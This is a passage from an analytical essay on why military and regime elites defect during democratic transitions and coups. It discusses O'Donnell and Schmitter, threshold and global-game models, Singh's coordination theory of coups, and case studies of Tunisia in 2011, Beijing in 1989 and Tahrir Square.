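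But the general has to consider whether the opposition can keep its promise, and O'Donnell and Schmitter's own advice shows why he might doubt it. They thought that where atrocities were recent and widespread, as in Argentina, ignoring them would be the worst of the bad options, and they recommended trials despite "the enormous risks". An Argentine officer who read that would have been unwise to rely on moderates' promises of amnesty, however sincere. So whether a pact can persuade officers depends partly on what the army has already done.

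### Fortune, skill and craft

Schmitter took much of his vocabulary from Machiavelli. People act from necessity when they fear losing what they have or need something they lack. Fortune means events they could not foresee or avoid, which Machiavelli estimated to be about half of what happens. Virtù, or skill, is the ability to assess a changing situation, notice the unintended consequences of one's own acts and adjust.

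Fortune took very different forms in the countries the project studied. António Salazar, Portugal's long-serving dictator, had accumulated gold reserves that freed the new government from many economic constraints for about eighteen months. In Italy, members of Mussolini's regime challenged him when he was depressed and under great personal stress. Apparently because of this and his faith in his own charisma, he did not mobilise the Fascist Party to defend himself. His mood may have mattered a great deal, but it did not result from persuasion.

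Adolfo Suárez, the prime minister who led Spain's transition, is the project's best example of skill. He had set out a plan for a democratic pact before he took office, and he calculated that tolerating the Communist Party would be less damaging than repressing it. During the negotiations over its legalisation, the party recognised the legitimacy of the army and the national flag. It also avoided organising inside the armed forces. Middlebrook reports the view that this restraint was crucial in keeping the army united, neutral and loyal to the democratic process.

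But skill is of little use to someone the other side won't trust. Konstantinos Karamanlis could lead Greece back to civilian rule partly because he had taken no part in the 1967 coup. Eduardo Frei, a former president of Chile, might have been just as persuasive in other respects, but he could not easily play the same role in his country because the left held him partly responsible for the 1973 coup.

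Schmitter's early paper also considers how to win over soldiers. He thinks it is safest to convince them that they can best protect the army's corporate interests by supporting a transfer of power or staying neutral. If they resist, they risk dividing the army, compromising it morally, or even provoking a violent uprising that disbands it. He considers it riskier to appeal to rival cliques or to officers with blocked promotions, because they may seize power and keep it. Schmitter therefore believed that argument could move officers, but he expected it to work through the interests that structuralists emphasise.

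Giuseppe Di Palma, a political scientist who described democratisation as a craft, made a more optimistic case in 1990. He accepted that some social and economic conditions make democracy less likely. But what is generally true of a type of country may not hold in a particular one, and he thought politicians could influence the outcome through their choice of allies, timing and the rules they offered. People who feared democracy might accept it if the rules gave them a fair chance of winning later.

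Di Palma is right that a probable outcome is not a necessary one. But if prior conditions explain only part of an outcome, the rest might be due to luck or unmeasured conditions rather than craft. To show that craft mattered, we need evidence of what particular politicians did and how others responded, as we partly have for Suárez.

### How far the claim reaches

O'Donnell and Schmitter's claim is about how dictatorships open and what happens before a new regime is in place. They did not claim that every elite can be persuaded, and thought that neither money nor argument was likely to move the core hard-liners. They knew of no case in which a strongman who had taken personal command of a military regime began or guided a transition. Such rulers left only by dying or being overthrown. They also thought that opponents alone could not force out a regime that remained united and was both able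 and willing to repress them.

O'Donnell and Schmitter compare a transition to a disorderly game of chess on several boards at once, in which players argue over the rules and try to cheat. But the players may not take the king, which stands for the property rights of the bourgeoisie, or threaten the queen, which stands for the armed forces' existence and hierarchy. If they do, the army may kick over the board. A structuralist would probably also have identified property rights and the armed forces as the limits on a transition.

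Liberalising also differs from defecting. A soft-liner may open the regime to preserve it, with the ruler's approval, or may even be the ruler. Many soft-liners had months or years to reconsider, unlike an officer facing an approaching crowd.

O'Donnell and Schmitter did not think their argument worked equally well in reverse, which is its most important limit for anyone studying seizures of power. They observed that democracies usually fall to conspiracies of a few people, and that democratic politicians facing a breakdown often seemed powerless to change their alliances or habits. They agreed with Juan Linz and Alfred Stepan, who had studied such breakdowns, that better decisions could have prevented them. But they still thought that large structural forces constrained people more tightly when a democracy was collapsing than when a dictatorship was opening. This was a broad impression that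 they did not measure. Even so, nobody can cite their book as evidence that generals are equally free to choose when a president asks them for help with a coup.

### Can we identify soft-liners before they act?

If we call a general a soft-liner because he supported an opening, we cannot then explain the opening by saying that soft-liners supported it. O'Donnell and Schmitter acknowledge in a note that they infer the labels from people's behaviour during the transition, and that people can move from one group to the other. This makes the labels useful for describing a transition but much less useful for predicting one. Structuralists have the same problem when they infer an army's interests from whether it opened fire.

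Georgios Papadopoulos, who led the Greek dictatorship after the 1967 coup, is hard to classify. In 1973 he tried to liberalise, and hard-liners under Dimitrios Ioannidis removed him. He might have been a hard-liner who changed his mind, a soft-liner who had waited for the right moment, or a ruler looking for a safer way to stay in office. We would need evidence from before 1973 to decide between these. Suárez is easier to classify because he described his plan before he had the power to carry it out.

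A second difficulty is that the split may result from the regime's troubles rather than cause them. Mainwaring (1989), in *Transitions to Democracy and Democratic Consolidation*, largely accepts that regimes liberalise only when they are divided, but argues that focusing only on these divisions neglects the opposition. Officers may first quarrel over something unrelated to democracy, such as whether to open the economy to foreign trade. Protesters take advantage of the quarrel, the regime weakens, and only then do some insiders start to favour liberalisation, perhaps to limit their losses. Mainwaring thinks Argentina between 1969 and 1973 may have followed this pattern.

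O'Donnell and Schmitter can reply that they allowed for "indirect" consequences of divisions and recognised the opposition's influence in Argentina. That reply defends the claim by weakening it, because almost any regime that gives way under pressure will contain some people who wanted to concede sooner than others.

Critics also accuse this approach of voluntarism, meaning that it credits leaders with more freedom than they had. One version holds that prior conditions determine who becomes a soft-liner. O'Donnell and Schmitter's own book offers plenty of support for this. Army officers had less to fear from a civilian government where a separate political police had carried out most of the repression, as in Portugal and Franco's Spain. In countries such as Argentina and Uruguay, the armed forces as an institution had carried it out, so more officers had reason to resist. In some regimes,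 professional officers turned towards civilian rule because the security agencies had grown powerful enough to interfere with promotions and spy on members of the regime.

Middlebrook's *Prospects for Democracy* shows that the project considered such conditions from the start. Participants in the 1979 workshop discussed how a transition might depend on the length of authoritarian rule, how the regime came to power, its social base, the role of the military, its institutions and its use of repression. They warned that these factors did not have simple effects. For example, success might make a regime's leaders feel safe enough to open up, but failure might convince more people that democracy was worth a compromise. We may therefore be able to tell from an officer's position that he is more likely than his colleagues to become a soft-liner, but not whether or when he will.

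### Do the cases generalise?

Most of the countries in the project had professional armies whose officers could return to barracks and carry on with their careers. By Geddes's reasoning, such regimes are the most likely to split and withdraw. O'Donnell and Schmitter treated Nicaragua as an exception because the dictator Anastasio Somoza's forces were hard to distinguish from his ruling clique. They thought armed insurrection was probably the only way out of such a regime. Michael Bratton and Nicolas van de Walle later found that African transitions in the early 1990s typically began with popular protest, and that insiders split over access to patronage more than over whether to liberalise.

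Almost seventy more countries tried to become democratic after the project's first cases. In *Reflections on 'Transitology'*, Schmitter reviews more than twenty-five years of this evidence and concludes that uncertainty and individual action do make transitions a distinctive kind of politics. But he found that the extent of both varied much more than he had expected. They were greatest in early cases, above all in Portugal after 1974, and tended to diminish later.

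He suggests several reasons. Later reformers could copy successful examples such as Spain. More transitions took place through pacts or on terms the old rulers imposed, both of which reduced uncertainty. Regional organisations, especially the European Union, rewarded democratic behaviour and punished attempts to reverse it. Propertied and privileged groups also discovered that democracy protected their interests at least as well as dictatorship had.

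That last reason fits neither side neatly. The groups' interests had stayed the same, as a structuralist would expect, but the groups had been wrong about how democracy would affect them. They seem to have learned this mainly by watching what happened, and it is unclear whether any argument could have convinced them beforehand.

### Combining structure and choice

Terry Karl, who had taken part in the project, proposed the term "structured contingency" in 1990. She argued that people make real choices during a transition, but that existing economic structures and institutions determine which options are available and make some more attractive than others. Those choices may then become structures that limit later politicians.

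Karl developed the idea from Venezuela. Oil had ruined much of the country's agriculture and with it the power of rural landowners, so no strong right-wing party emerged to defend them. Oil also gave the government money to share out without taking it from anyone in particular. In 1958 the two main centrist parties agreed to hold free elections and guaranteed each other access to the state and its oil revenue. They had learned from a coup in 1948 and the decade of authoritarian rule that followed. In Karl's account, oil made this agreement possible but did not force the party leaders to sign it.

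In a 1999 article, James Mahoney and Richard Snyder distinguished three ways of combining structure and agency. A "funnel" explanation starts with large social conditions and works down to individual decisions, using each level to explain what the previous one could not. For Venezuela, it would begin with oil and end with the party leaders of 1958. A path-dependent explanation follows events forwards, showing how choices at a critical moment close off later alternatives. It would trace how the 1958 pact constrained the politicians who inherited it. An eclectic explanation treats structural and individual factors as separate influences on the outcome, without ordering them by level or sequence.

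The funnel is probably the most natural way to study a single defection, but it can lead analysts to label whatever they can't explain as choice. Suppose rank, sect and pay explain how most of an army behaves, but not what one brigadier did. He may have made a contingent choice, or he may have had a debt or a family quarrel that nobody recorded. Ermakoff addresses part of this problem by trying to specify when a situation becomes indeterminate, instead of inferring indeterminacy from the failure of other explanations.

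### When rulers bring democracy by mistake

In a 2020 article on democratisations since 1800, Daniel Treisman found that theories in which incumbents deliberately chose to share or surrender power could explain at most about a third of cases. In about two thirds, democracy came because incumbents made mistakes while trying to prevent it. They lost elections they had called or wars they had started, ignored unrest until it overthrew them, began limited reforms they could not control, or chose a leader who was secretly a democrat. Treisman linked these errors to biases such as overconfidence and the illusion of control.

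Mainwaring had described similar errors in Latin America. Hugo Banzer, Bolivia's military president, began an electoral transition in November 1977 without sensing that he was losing. In Argentina, General Alejandro Lanusse conceded almost everything he had hoped to block. Mainwaring thinks many such rulers mistake the silence they have imposed for support.

Rulers' mistakes count against the idea that what a ruler stands to gain or lose alone determines what he does. A president who calls an election to stay in power and loses it would presumably have acted differently had he known the result, so his belief about the result affected his choice. But earlier conditions may have produced that belief, since a dictator who punishes criticism will predictably hear little of it.

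Treisman's count also covers only democratisations, so it cannot show how often the same gambles succeed. In 1980, Augusto Pinochet held a plebiscite in Chile and stayed in power, while Uruguay's military rulers held one and lost.

A mistake also doesn't show that the person who made it was persuadable. Banzer may have misjudged the public without anyone trying to mislead him. And an overconfident ruler might be persuadable in only one direction, easy to flatter into holding an election but almost impossible to warn against it.

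The cases in which a regime chose a secret democrat come closest. There the elites who appointed him made the mistake, and someone stood to gain from it. If the candidate hid his views to get the job, he influenced their choice as he intended. If he became a democrat only after taking office, they were unlucky. To tell which, we would need to know what he believed at the time and what he told them.

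## How each person's choice depends on what others are expected to do

An officer who knows what he wants may still be unsure whether to defect, because the reward for defecting depends on whether the ruler falls. If the ruler falls, a defector will usually be better off than if he had stayed loyal, perhaps because the new government lets him keep his post instead of putting him on trial. Call this gain G. If the ruler survives, the defector will usually be worse off, perhaps because he faces a court martial. Call this loss L. Let p be the officer's estimate of the chance that the ruler will fall.

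Defecting is then worth pG − (1 − p)L more to him than staying loyal. This is positive when

p > L / (G + L)

and the fraction on the right is his defection threshold. The formula assumes that his own decision doesn't noticeably change p, which is reasonable for a captain but less so for the head of the army.

If G and L are both 8, the threshold is 0.50, so the officer defects once he thinks the ruler is more likely than not to fall. An officer in a stacked army might have a G of 1, because the next government will distrust him anyway, and an L of 12, because he would be giving up so much. His threshold is 12/13, or about 0.92. If both officers believe the ruler has a 70% chance of falling, the first will defect and the second will stay. These numbers are invented, but they show why it can be misleading to argue about whether interests or beliefs decide, since an officer's interests set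 his threshold and his beliefs determine whether he has reached it.

If L is positive and G is zero or less, he will not defect, no matter what he believes about the outcome. Alawi officers in Syria were in this position if they were sure that a victorious opposition would ruin them whatever they did. A believable promise to spare defectors might have persuaded them, but only by raising G. An officer who would rather face a court martial than live with having shot at a crowd has an L of zero or less. If he also expects to gain from the ruler's fall, he will defect without waiting to see what anyone else does.

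### Ten officers

Most officers do wait, because p depends largely on what their colleagues do. In a group of ten, for example, each officer might think that the ruler is safe if nobody defects, and that each defection by a colleague adds ten percentage points to the chance that the ruler falls. The officer with a threshold of 0.50 would move after six others had. The stacked officer wouldn't move even after all nine colleagues had, because p would be only 0.90.

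We can therefore describe each officer by how many others he needs to see defect first. Suppose the ten officers need 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first defects on his own, which is enough for the second, those two are enough for the third, and this continues until all ten have defected. If the second officer needs 2 instead of 1, the first still defects, but nobody else does, because the others all need to see at least two defectors.

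The average number of others that an officer needs has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. Someone who saw just the results would probably conclude that the first group hated the ruler and the second was devoted to him.

This fragility depends on how the thresholds are spaced. If an eleventh officer also needed only one other to move, he would fill the gap and everyone would defect after all. In a large army, where many people have similar thresholds, a single change of mind should usually matter less. But a ruler may depend on only a dozen generals, and the thresholds of so few people are likely to have gaps between them.

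The sociologist Mark Granovetter made this argument in 1978 by imagining a hundred people in a square deciding whether to riot. He wanted to show that we cannot infer what a crowd's members want from what the crowd does.

### Stable interests and changing expectations

Adam Przeworski applied similar reasoning to dictatorships in his early work for the transitions project. He drew a diagram with two lines, showing how a member of the regime fares if he joins a move to open it up and if he doesn't, depending on how many others join. The move needs k people to succeed. If fewer than k − 1 others join, he will suffer for joining and is better off staying out. Once k − 1 others have joined, the move will succeed if he joins too, and staying out becomes the dangerous choice. Collier and Norden (1991), in *Strategic Choice Models of Political Change in Latin America*, trace this version to the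 economist Thomas Schelling. They trace Guillermo O'Donnell's later model, of how new democracies can prevent coups, to Granovetter.

Przeworski concluded that people's interests can be a poor guide to their behaviour in a crisis, even if those interests stay the same, because their expectations of success change so quickly. He also suggested that some supposed causes of a regime's collapse work as signals. When the founder is dying or the economy is in trouble, every insider can see that somebody may soon make a move and that it might be unsafe to be left behind. A rumour can have the same effect. Some of the conditions that structuralists list can therefore also be interpreted as signals. An empty treasury reduces what a ruler can pay his officers, and each officer also knows that the others have noticed.

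Expectations alone don't determine these choices, however. Collier and Norden point out that Przeworski thought a regime would not collapse until someone had organised an alternative that gave isolated individuals a real choice. Before then, even people who want change see no chance of success. In O'Donnell's model, the stakes can also change. He complained that joining a coup in Latin America had too often been a "very low-cost decision", and wanted governments to make the consequences more severe. With G at 8, cutting L from 8 to 2 lowers the threshold from 0.50 to 0.20, so a government that punishes failed plotters lightly makes the next plot easier to join.

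The economist Timur Kuran added that the thresholds are hidden. People under a dictatorship conceal what they think, which he called preference falsification, so neither the ruler nor their colleagues know how close they are to changing sides. In an article on the eastern European revolutions of 1989, he imagined a ten-person society in which one woman has an unpleasant experience at a government ministry. She becomes slightly more willing to protest, and this is enough to bring nearly everyone else onto the streets.

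Kuran's argument explains why a revolution can surprise everybody and yet seem inevitable a year later. Afterward, people who kept quiet until the end have good reason to say they had always opposed the ruler, and historians find grievances everywhere. But a surprising outcome may still have been fixed in advance. To show that a revolution was contingent, we would need evidence that the crisis itself changed somebody's threshold or what people believed about the others.

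### How private information can settle the outcome

The officers' interests in Geddes's model were compatible with either a coup or no coup. Economists have found conditions under which such a game has only one possible outcome. They use global games, in which each person has slightly different private information about the situation. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced these in 1993, and Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin later used them to study currency crises.

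Suppose everyone in a large officer corps has the same G and L, and the ruler falls if at least a fraction θ of them defect. If they all know θ exactly and it lies between 0 and 1, the only possible outcomes are that everybody defects or that nobody does.

Now suppose that each officer has only a rough impression of θ, from gossip in the mess or the mood of his own unit, and that these impressions differ slightly. An officer who thinks the ruler will fall even if nobody defects will defect. An officer with a slightly less alarming impression realises that some of his colleagues have probably seen something worse and will defect, so he does too, and the same reasoning applies to the next officer along. Similarly, officers who think the ruler is invulnerable will stay, which gives slightly less confident officers a reason to stay as well. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single level of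 confidence in the ruler, below which officers defect and above which they stay.

We can find it from the choice of an officer whose impression puts him exactly on the borderline. If the officers began with no strong shared view of θ, he can't tell whether most colleagues have a more alarming impression than his or a less alarming one, so every possible fraction of defectors seems equally likely to him. The chance that at least θ of them defect is therefore 1 − θ. He is indifferent when this equals his threshold, L/(G + L), which gives θ = G/(G + L). With G and L both at 8, the ruler falls if losing fewer than half of the officers would bring him down. With the stacked officers' payoffs of 1 and 12, he falls only if losing fewer than about 8% of them would bring him down.

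This is probably the best answer a structuralist can give to the coordination argument. Everyone in the model is guessing what everyone else will do, yet stakes that existed before the crisis determine who wins. But the officers have to reason through many steps about one another, which frightened people with an hour to decide may not do.

The result also depends on officers relying mainly on private information. Each officer learns something about the ruler from a public announcement, but he also knows that the others heard it and that they know he did. If the public information is precise enough relative to the officers' private information, the model again has two possible outcomes, and an announcement may determine which one occurs.

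The Spanish coup attempt of 1981 included both kinds of message. In Geddes's account, King Juan Carlos's telephone calls to senior commanders helped to defeat it. In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who studies coups, instead credits the television broadcast the king made in military uniform with all his medals. Commanders could learn where the king stood from either a call or the broadcast, but the broadcast also let them know that every other commander could have learned it. Because the calls and the broadcast happened on the same night, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

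### Coups as coordination

Singh developed this idea in *Seizing Power* (2014). He argues that a coup is a coordination game, rather than a battle won by the stronger side or a kind of election among officers won by the more popular side, as people often think. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* summarises his advice to plotters, which is to convince the armed forces that almost everybody already supports the coup and that any resistance is minor. This is why plotters rush to the radio station. Singh calls this persuasion "making a fact", and thinks a broadcast should claim victory instead of listing the government's crimes.

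Singh's evidence includes statistics on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and detailed studies of seven in Ghana and one in the Soviet Union. According to Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They chose the side they thought would win, partly because they felt responsible for their soldiers. In Moscow in August 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, but his camp spread the message that they were feeble old men whose troops were deserting. The plotters became almost sure their soldiers would disobey and called off the attack on parliament at the last moment.

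If a coup's success depends on coordination, senior officers should succeed more often, because colleagues will take their claim to speak for the army more seriously. Singh did find that the chance of success rises with rank. The clearest figures are in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021), which counts 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017. Of these, 229 succeeded, meaning that the plotters held power for at least ten days.

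| Who led the attempt | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Elite officers | 191 | 76.4% |
| Combat officers | 286 | 29% |

Elite officers here include defence ministers, service chiefs and members of a ruling junta, and combat officers are everyone else in the military. The division usually follows rank, but not always. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel both when he led Egypt's coup of 1952 and when he pushed aside General Naguib in 1954. Albrecht and colleagues count the first as a combat officers' coup and the second as an elite one, because by 1954 Nasser belonged to the junta.

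The gap is large, but coordination is only one possible reason for it. Sutton (2016), reviewing Singh's *Seizing Power*, points out that the book's statistical case relies on just two correlates, rank and the outcomes of earlier coups, and that higher rank may simply bring more hard power, since a general commands more tanks than a captain.

Plotters also choose when to act. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that they move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate reflects their own balance of risk and reward. Under the threshold formula, this could produce a gap in success rates between ranks. If generals have more to lose from a failed coup than captains do, they will wait for better odds and so succeed more often, even if they are no better at coordinating others.

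The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* suggests that plotters may be able to make a convincing broadcast only if the military or the public already regards the government as illegitimate. It also questions Singh's use of a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana. The plotters there controlled the messages and created enough confusion to discourage senior officers from resisting, but loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them.

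Orbach argues against Singh that ideology matters, citing two coup attempts. In Germany in July 1944, the officers who tried to kill Hitler and those who opposed them agreed that soldiers would not follow a coup while he was alive. When the radio announced that he had survived, even some of the plot's supporters deserted it. In Japan in February 1936, junior officers seized much of central Tokyo, and their prospects looked fairly good until the emperor ordered the army to suppress them. I think these cases are compatible with Singh's main argument, though not with his dismissal of ideology. Even a German general who did not admire Hitler had reason not to join the coup if he believed that his soldiers did.

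Turkey's failed coup of 2016 is harder for Singh to explain. The plotters seized a television station and broadcast to the nation, as he would have advised, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared live by mobile phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. When people have many sources of news, plotters can't easily control what each officer thinks the others have heard.

### Tunisia, 14 January 2011

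On 14 January 2011 Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, who had ruled Tunisia for more than twenty years, flew to Saudi Arabia and never returned to power. The sociologist Jean-Baptiste Gallopin reconstructed the day almost hour by hour. He used media reports, interviews with key figures and a leaked 1,200-page judicial file, according to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *When Militaries Turn Against Authoritarians* (2025).

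Gallopin (2018), in *Fear, Violence, and Restraint*, argues that a mutiny becomes likely when reserve forces will soon have to kill civilians on a large scale. By then the regime's collapse has begun to look possible. Officers become unsure what their colleagues will do and look for clues, sometimes relying on scant or false information. Then they follow one another in either backing the ruler or turning against him. In his view, officers' expectations of one another drive this process more than their preferences, positions or institutional rules, so a few mutineers can lead an entire force to mutiny.

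In Tunisia the mutiny began with Samir Tarhouni, whose police anti-terrorism unit was guarding the interior ministry against a huge demonstration. Tadros bases this account, in *The Story of the Tunisian Revolution*, on an investigation by two Tunisian journalists. Tarhouni learned from a friend at the airport that the Trabelsis, the president's hated in-laws, were trying to leave the country. He told his men that they would have to shoot, that the family would come back once things were calm, and that everyone would then blame the unit for the killings. He took eleven of his men to the airport and detained the Trabelsis, saying he had "orders from above".

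He had no orders, but he said the same thing by telephone to an old friend who had just taken command of a special unit of the National Guard, and to the head of a rapid intervention unit that he himself had once led. Both came to help. By the time he confessed, he had about 170 men with him. His colleagues stayed with him instead of turning their weapons on him, as Gallopin recounts in *If a Dictator Rises, Protest, Even Armed Resistance, Won't Work Without the Military's Help*. Minutes later Ali Seriati, the president's head of security, persuaded Ben Ali to board the plane, saying he feared a bloodbath.

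The two commanders thought at first that they were obeying an order, so their decision only really became a coordination game when Tarhouni confessed. Their men were already at the airport beside his, so they could expect punishment if the president survived, even if they now walked away. That left them with less to lose by continuing, and with three units involved, the president's position probably looked weaker. Tarhouni's lie had therefore changed both their stakes and their beliefs. This is a very clear case of persuadable choice, although he was lying to people who knew him and had reason to trust him.

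### Conflicting accounts of the day

*How Erroneous Beliefs Trigger Authoritarian Collapse* (Wolf 2025) gives a different account, based on 206 court statements, 99 interviews, video footage and recorded telephone calls. In it, Tarhouni set out for the airport at about 4.30 p.m., after his wife, who worked there, told him that Ben Ali was on the presidential plane and about to leave. Tarhouni concluded that the regime was finished. In fact, Ben Ali had gone to the airport to see his family off. He decided to fly with them only after hearing about the mutiny, and he expected to come back soon.

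Tadros puts Tarhouni's arrival at 2.35 p.m., nearly two hours before Ben Ali left his palace. If Wolf's timing is right, Tarhouni moved because he mistakenly thought Ben Ali had already fallen, so p seemed close to 1. If Tadros's is right, he moved while Ben Ali was still in the capital and in charge, out of anger and fear of taking the blame, which makes him much more like the officer who needs nobody else to go first. Much of the evidence for either version comes from testimony given after the revolution, when many officials exaggerated their part in it.

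Wolf also denies that Tarhouni set off a cascade of defections. Senior officials tried to stop him, and the army stayed loyal. This is hard to reconcile with the two units that joined him, but it seems right about the army and the ministers. They abandoned Ben Ali only after his plane had left at 5.47 p.m. and news had spread that he had fled for good. Within an hour the prime minister, Mohamed Ghannouchi, announced on television that he was taking over as interim president. According to Tadros, Ben Ali then rang from the plane to curse him, and Ghannouchi replied that he was Ben Ali's loyal servant and that the president could come back whenever he wanted. But crowds were already celebrating because they believed Ben Ali had gone for good, and that belief made it true by making it dangerous for anyone to try to bring him back. Wolf thinks that if Ben Ali had stayed in Tunisia, the regime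 might well have survived, at least for a while.

Wolf finds no evidence that the Tunisian army sided with the protesters, which is a problem for structural accounts that try to explain why it did. Soldiers killed some protesters, and the army's chief of staff, Rachid Ammar, testified shortly afterwards that he had supported President Ben Ali throughout. The well-known story that Ammar refused an order to shoot came from an opposition website, which, according to Tadros, later admitted spreading it to create mistrust inside the regime. Some scholars still think the army helped to push Ben Ali out. But if Wolf is right, Tunisia supports Bellin's classification of armies less than it first appears to, because the force that broke ranks was an elite police unit.

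### Did old grievances decide who was ready to move?

A structuralist can accept nearly all of this and still ask where the thresholds came from. Tunisians had been making the same complaint about the Trabelsis as Tarhouni for years. If long-standing resentment had brought many officers close to defecting, many other incidents might have set them off, and the details of that afternoon have little wider importance.

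In a related argument, Tadros concludes that the collapse was inevitable. Ben Ali had coup-proofed his regime by setting up several security agencies with the same job and deliberately appointing rivals to run them. The defence minister, Ridha Grira, spent the week convinced that Seriati was plotting a coup, and had him arrested soon after the president's plane took off. Seriati was alarmed by a helicopter near the palace, though he had requested it himself that morning. In a system like this, hardly anyone could check whether Tarhouni really had orders.

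The divisions help explain why one lie spread so far, and Wolf agrees that Ben Ali's personal style of rule made the rumour of his flight easier to believe. But "inevitable" is too strong. The same divisions had existed for much of Ben Ali's rule, and Tadros himself thinks they had served Ben Ali well until then. They made confusion likely in a crisis, but that confusion might have led to a different result, such as Tarhouni's arrest before anyone joined him.

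Gallopin told the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation that it would be a mistake to see defection primarily as a symptom of old grievances. His best evidence is how the mutiny spread. The other two commanders came because of what Tarhouni told them, and they stayed after learning the truth, when leaving might have meant fighting their colleagues. They could have done both without sharing Tarhouni's anger. But perhaps officers with no grievance would have gone home or arrested him. To find out, we would need to know what the commanders thought of Ben Ali before January 2011 and compare them with officers who heard the same story and refused to come.

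Gallopin's other cases show that expectations can also hold an army together. In Beijing in 1989, the first attempt to send in troops failed amid confusion, shirking and insubordination, but no officer began an open rebellion that others could join. The government withdrew the troops, brought in units from remote regions and indoctrinated them intensively, so that when they advanced they expected the protests to fail. This required time, obedient commanders and soldiers with few ties to the city, all of which the government had before the crisis began.

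## How framing affects what elites take their interests to be

An officer has to estimate the gain and loss that the threshold formula treats as known, and his estimate depends partly on what he thinks is going on. He might see clearing a square as a few hours of unpleasant police work, or as the one act people will remember him for. The Chinese government indoctrinated its soldiers in 1989, which would have been pointless if their interests alone determined what they would do.

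Blyth (2003), in *Structures Do Not Come with an Instruction Sheet*, argues that political scientists treat interests as much more ready-made than they are. As his title suggests, someone's position may give him a great deal at stake without making clear how to protect it. A finance minister in a slump wants a recovery, for example, but he needs some theory of the economy to decide whether to cut spending or raise it. A general who wants to preserve the army needs some view of whether shooting at a crowd would save it or wreck it. This goes further than the coordination argument, because even an officer who knew exactly what all his colleagues would do might not know which side he should want to win.

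Framing means describing the same facts differently, for example as "restoring order" or "firing on the people", without giving someone new information. A colonel who hears that the next brigade has gone home will probably think the ruler more likely to fall, but if he hears someone call the crowd "the people", he learns nothing he couldn't see for himself. In practice framing and new information often come together, since "restoring order" implies that the crowd has been disorderly, which may be false. A description that everyone hears can also affect expectations. An officer who hears the whole city calling an operation a massacre can guess that the next government's prosecutors will call it one too.

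### What a new description can change

Hochschild's *How Ideas Affect Actions* defines interests as recognised material or physical desires and distinguishes them from ideas, which concern who one is, what is right and how to understand what is happening. A frame can therefore change an officer's view of which group he belongs to, which duty applies and which of his interests is at stake.

Most generals have several interests, and a frame can draw attention to one of them. Talk of stability may make a general think of his income, and talk of the army's honour may make him think of his reputation, though neither changes his finances. When General Xu Qinxian objected to the martial law order in 1989, he warned his superiors that the task might make someone "a sinner of history". His superiors wanted troops in Beijing within two days, but he was thinking about how people would judge the operation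 decades later.

Xu and his superiors also disagreed about which duty applied. His handwritten notes of the briefing, which the prosecutor read out at his trial, record that the leadership had defined the protests as "turmoil". In the transcript published by Human Rights in China, Xu says he called them a mass political movement, which the government should resolve mainly by political means. If force was necessary, he thought the police should be enough, and the field army could wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. He and his superiors disagreed about what kind of event it was, and so about who should deal with it, though they do not seem to have disagreed much about what people were doing in the streets.

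In Syria in 2011, demonstrators and the regime gave soldiers different accounts of which group they belonged to. *Beyond Structure and Contingency* (Bennani-Chraïbi, 2017) describes demonstrators chanting that Sunnis and Alawis were united, while the regime denounced "sectarian sedition" and presented itself as the only guarantor of tolerance between faiths. An Alawi lieutenant could see the demonstrators as people he had something in common with or as a threat to his family, depending on which account he believed. The regime also released jihadists from prison, which, whatever its reasons, would have made its description of the uprising more accurate. So if Alawi soldiers came to believe that description, we can't attribute their belief to the framing alone.

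### Two colonels with the same pay

Imagine two colonels with identical pay, posts and prospects, who agree that the ruler has an even chance of surviving. One believes the army exists to protect the state from threats at home and abroad. The other believes it exists to fight foreign armies. Both are ordered to clear a square. The first finds the order distasteful but considers it part of his job, so he obeys. The second considers it a misuse of the army and finds reasons to delay. Someone who knew only their pay and prospects would have expected them to act alike.

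A structuralist could add professional pride to the second colonel's payoffs, so that he loses less by refusing. But if anything that moves a person counts as one of his interests, then the claim that interests decide is true by definition and can't explain what colonels do.

A better reply is that the two men may have learned their ideas at military academy twenty years earlier. Bou Nassif's *Why the Egyptian Army Didn't Shoot* (MERIP, 2013) gives some support to this. After Israel defeated Egypt in 1967, Egyptian officers became reluctant to do police work because they thought it made the army worse at fighting. They intervened without enthusiasm against bread riots in 1977 and a riot police mutiny in 1986, and returned to barracks as soon as they could. A retired major general told Bou Nassif that officers would not have shot civilians in 2011 because internal security was the job of the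 police. If the general was right, the officers' choice may have been fixed in advance, though more by their training than their pay. The thought experiment therefore shows that material interests may not be enough to explain a choice, but not that the choice was contingent.

Someone might persuade each colonel without changing his basic beliefs. The first might refuse to clear the square if he came to see the ruler as the main threat to the state. The second might clear it if he became convinced that a foreign power had organised the protest. Neither message would necessarily work on the other man, so the persuader would need to know what each thought the army was for.

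### Tahrir Square

For two weeks in 2011, Egyptian protesters offered the soldiers among them a new description of their job. The army entered central Cairo on the evening of 28 January, as crowds were defeating the riot police, and the protesters did not know whose side it was on. In *The army and the people are one hand!* (2014), Ketchley reconstructs what happened next from newspapers, video footage and interviews with protesters.

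When a column of tanks and armoured vehicles drove into Tahrir Square that night, a rumour spread that it had come to reinforce the police. Protesters set some of the vehicles alight with petrol, and pulled soldiers out and beat them. As the situation seemed about to get worse, a group crowded round the other tanks and chanted, "The army and the people are one hand." Soon the same crowd was embracing soldiers, sharing food with them and posing for photographs on their tanks.

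Ketchley calls this fraternisation. Activists had circulated a handbook recommending something similar, but he found no one who had read it among those who began fraternising, and he thinks they mostly improvised. One protester, Alia, told him that the chant began as a way to avoid violence, not to announce where the army stood. Many of the chanters still feared that the soldiers would attack them.

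Protesters also painted slogans on the vehicles, including "This is Egypt's army, not Mubarak's army." This slogan was close to a pure frame, because it gave soldiers no new information and only encouraged them to think of the country and the president as separate. On 5 February, after hearing the engines start, protesters began sleeping in the tracks of the tanks. This may have affected the soldiers' feelings, but it also changed their situation, because a driver could no longer obey an order to advance without killing someone.

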